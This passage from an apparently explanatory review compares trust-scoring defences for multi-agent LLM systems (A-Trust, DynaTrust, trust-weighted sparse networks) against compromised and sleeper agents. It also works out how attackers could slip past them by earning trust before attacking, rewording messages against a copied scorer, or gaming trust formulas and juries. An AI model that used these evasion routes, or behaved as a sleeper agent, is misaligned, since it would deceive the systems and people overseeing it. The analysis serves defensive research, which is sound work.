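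2. The system averages the attention that the model pays to the message, which gives one number for each of its 32 *attention heads*, components that run in parallel.
3. Six small classifiers use these numbers to estimate the probability that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.
4. If any estimate is above its threshold, the system withholds the message.

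He and colleagues trained the classifiers on more than 20,000 messages, in which each untrustworthy message had exactly one of these faults. They tested A-Trust against four attacks. One intercepts messages and rewrites them so that the group refuses its task. The others rewrite an agent's role description, insert errors into its output, or make it spread misinformation.

On physics questions with four fully connected agents, one of them compromised, A-Trust caught 81% to 88% of malicious messages, depending on the attack. Two other methods, one measuring how improbable the text is under a language model and the other using GPT-4o to rate the message, caught 44% to 61%. With three of the four agents compromised, A-Trust still caught 75% to 84% on physics and maths questions. A compromised majority can't outvote the system, because the separate model alone scores each message.

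The filter prevented most of the harm. The attack that makes the group refuse its task succeeded 24% of the time instead of 95%. For the other attacks, He and colleagues counted every wrong answer as a success for the attacker. Error rates under these attacks fell from 64–75% to 47–49%, close to the filtered group's 43% error rate without any attack.

The system also removes an agent if the filter flags more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions as untrustworthy. In the tests, this rule removed every attacker and no honest agent, but these attackers acted persistently. If the filter flags about 85% of malicious messages and 9% of honest ones, an agent would have to attack on about 93% of questions before an average of 80% of its messages were flagged. For an agent that attacks on half the questions, the average is 47%.

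He and colleagues discuss an attacker that first earns trust, but they did not test one. They argue that their records would expose even a short burst of attacks, but their removal rule contradicts this. The rule removes an agent only if at least 17 of its last 20 messages were flagged. If an honest-looking agent attacks on ten questions in a row, at most ten of those 20 are malicious. The filter would still stop most of the ten, but the agent would remain in the group.

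Because outsiders can't query the system, He and colleagues also consider it unrealistic that an attacker could adjust its messages until they pass. But Llama 3.1 8B is public, and they provide their code and training data, so an attacker could build its own copy. If the scorer catches 85% of malicious messages and each new wording has an independent chance of passing, an attacker that tries ten wordings has about an 80% chance of getting at least one through.

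### Trust used to save messages

The sparse network of Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, uses trust mainly to reduce cost. Each agent listens to only two of its five peers in a round, and the system chooses them by trust, stated confidence, disagreement with the listener, relevance to the task and message length. After each round, agent i's trust $T_i$ changes to

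$$T_i^{t+1}=\lambda T_i^t+(1-\lambda)\big(\rho V_i^t+(1-\rho)A_i^t\big)$$

where $V_i$ is a checker's score for its reasoning, $A_i$ measures its agreement with the majority, and λ and ρ are fixed weights between 0 and 1.

With six agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by 2026, the network answered 84.3% of a set of school maths problems correctly, compared with 82.0% when every agent heard from every other agent. The network also used about 70% less text. Without the trust weights, its accuracy fell to 81.5%.

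None of these agents was malicious, so the tests don't show whether the network can withstand an attack, including one by an agent that first earns trust. The formula gives some reason to doubt it. If ρ is one half, an agent that correctly contradicts a mistaken majority gains no more trust than one that repeats the mistake, even with a perfect checker. A compromised agent can therefore gain trust by agreeing with the others. It has little time to exploit this, because all agents start each question with equal trust and the discussion lasts at most three rounds. But the final vote multiplies trust by stated confidence, which the attacker can set freely.

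### A defence designed for betrayal

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, designed their system for *sleeper agents*, which behave well until a certain trigger appears. A small language model checks each instruction that one agent sends another. If the instruction looks suspicious, a jury of trusted agents with relevant roles votes on whether to block it. The outcome then changes the sender's trust score:

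$$T=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each safe instruction adds 1 to a, and each unsafe one adds a larger penalty Ψ to b. For important tasks, the system multiplies both amounts by the same factor. If T falls below 0.3, the system isolates the agent and replaces it with a copy that has an empty memory. Replacing the agent removes a trigger stored in memory, but not one trained into the model.

Li and colleagues claim that a single malicious act can make trust collapse, but in their formula this depends on how long the agent has behaved well. With Ψ = 10, it takes three detected attacks to bring the score below 0.3 after 10 safe instructions, and 24 after 100. A sleeper agent that waits before attacking can therefore stay in the group for longer, although the jury still blocks each attack it recognises.

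A larger penalty shortens this period but puts honest agents at risk. With Ψ = 100, an agent loses its place after three detected attacks, even if they follow 100 safe instructions. But an honest agent would also eventually lose its place if the jury wrongly flagged more than about 2.3% of its instructions, compared with 19% for Ψ = 10.

The jury adds another risk, because a sleeper agent that has behaved well for a long time could qualify as a juror. Jurors are agents with high trust scores, and the system weights their votes by trust and stated confidence.

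Li and colleagues report that, in tests on four multi-agent systems, DynaTrust blocked more than 86% of the malicious acts that the underlying model had not already refused. They mixed each harmful request with five ordinary programming tasks in random order, so an attack could come before the agent had built up much trust. This is closer to testing an intermittent attacker than testing betrayal after a long honest period. The attacks came from a standard collection of harmful requests. A false answer that looks harmless, such as a wrong number in a consensus game, would be harder for the jury to recognise.

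Other systems change how an agent's past record counts. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) updates each agent's credibility after every question according to its contribution to the answer. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) makes trust depend on the skill that a task requires. This could avoid penalising an honest agent for being weak at one kind of task, but separate records for ten skills would each contain only about a tenth of the evidence. *MiniRep* (2026) combines an agent's long-term reputation with its behaviour on the current task, so a sudden change can count against the agent however good its record is.

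The attackers in most of these tests follow a prompt, which may make them too easy to resist. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which an attacker trained to prevent agreement did so more effectively on average than one that was only prompted.

### Evidence the attacker does not write

A trust score computed from text depends on what the attacker wrote, so it lacks a wireless fingerprint's independence from the message. Reading a model's attention instead of asking it for a rating may make the score more accurate, but the input is still the attacker's message. More rounds don't solve this, because an attacker who has found a writing style that the scorer rates highly can use it in every message.

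Language-model agents can get closer to the physical case if someone other than the sender produces the evidence:

| Evidence | What it can expose | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that run an agent's code | code that doesn't do what the agent claims | faults on inputs that the tests don't cover |
| Logs kept by a tool, such as a search engine or database | searches or measurements that never happened | a misleading account of a real result |
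| Signed records of origin | altered quotations and forged sources | a genuine document that is false or irrelevant |

The sender must not be able to edit this evidence. A log that an agent writes about its own work is no more trustworthy than its other messages. An attacker that can read the tests in advance can also write code that passes only those tests.

Tests fit the theory best because they give a score for each piece of work. Suppose honest agents' programs pass a hidden test 90% of the time and sabotaged ones 60%. If each task has a new program and test, an agent could use the margin from the trusted-neighbourhood algorithm. An attacker that sabotages every program would reach the margin after about 42 tasks, and one that sabotages 30% of them after about 835. Radios may exchange that many messages quickly, but a group of agents could take months to complete 835 programming tasks.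 Rerunning the same test on the same program would not speed this up, because it adds no new evidence.

Signed records and tool logs are harder to turn into a score that falls whenever an agent attacks, because an agent can sign a false statement with its own key or misreport the result of a database search that the log shows it ran. These records are more useful for checking particular claims. If an agent says it ran a search but the search engine's log has no such entry, its peers can reject the claim without knowing the agent's past record.

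None of these studies measures how well tests, logs or signed records identify a dishonest agent over time. Gou and Liu let their checker run code or compare answers with retrieved documents, but their study included no dishonest agents. He and colleagues found that their attention scores alone flagged a third of messages that had no factual error, so they send uncertain factual claims to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checks them with Google Search. Their detection rates cover the combined system, so they don't show how much the searches contributed.

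Abedini and colleagues come closest to solving this by asking agents questions whose answers the owner already knows. The answer key doesn't depend on what the agents write, and the researchers tested the method on an agent that first earned trust. But the key only covers questions the owner could already answer without the group.
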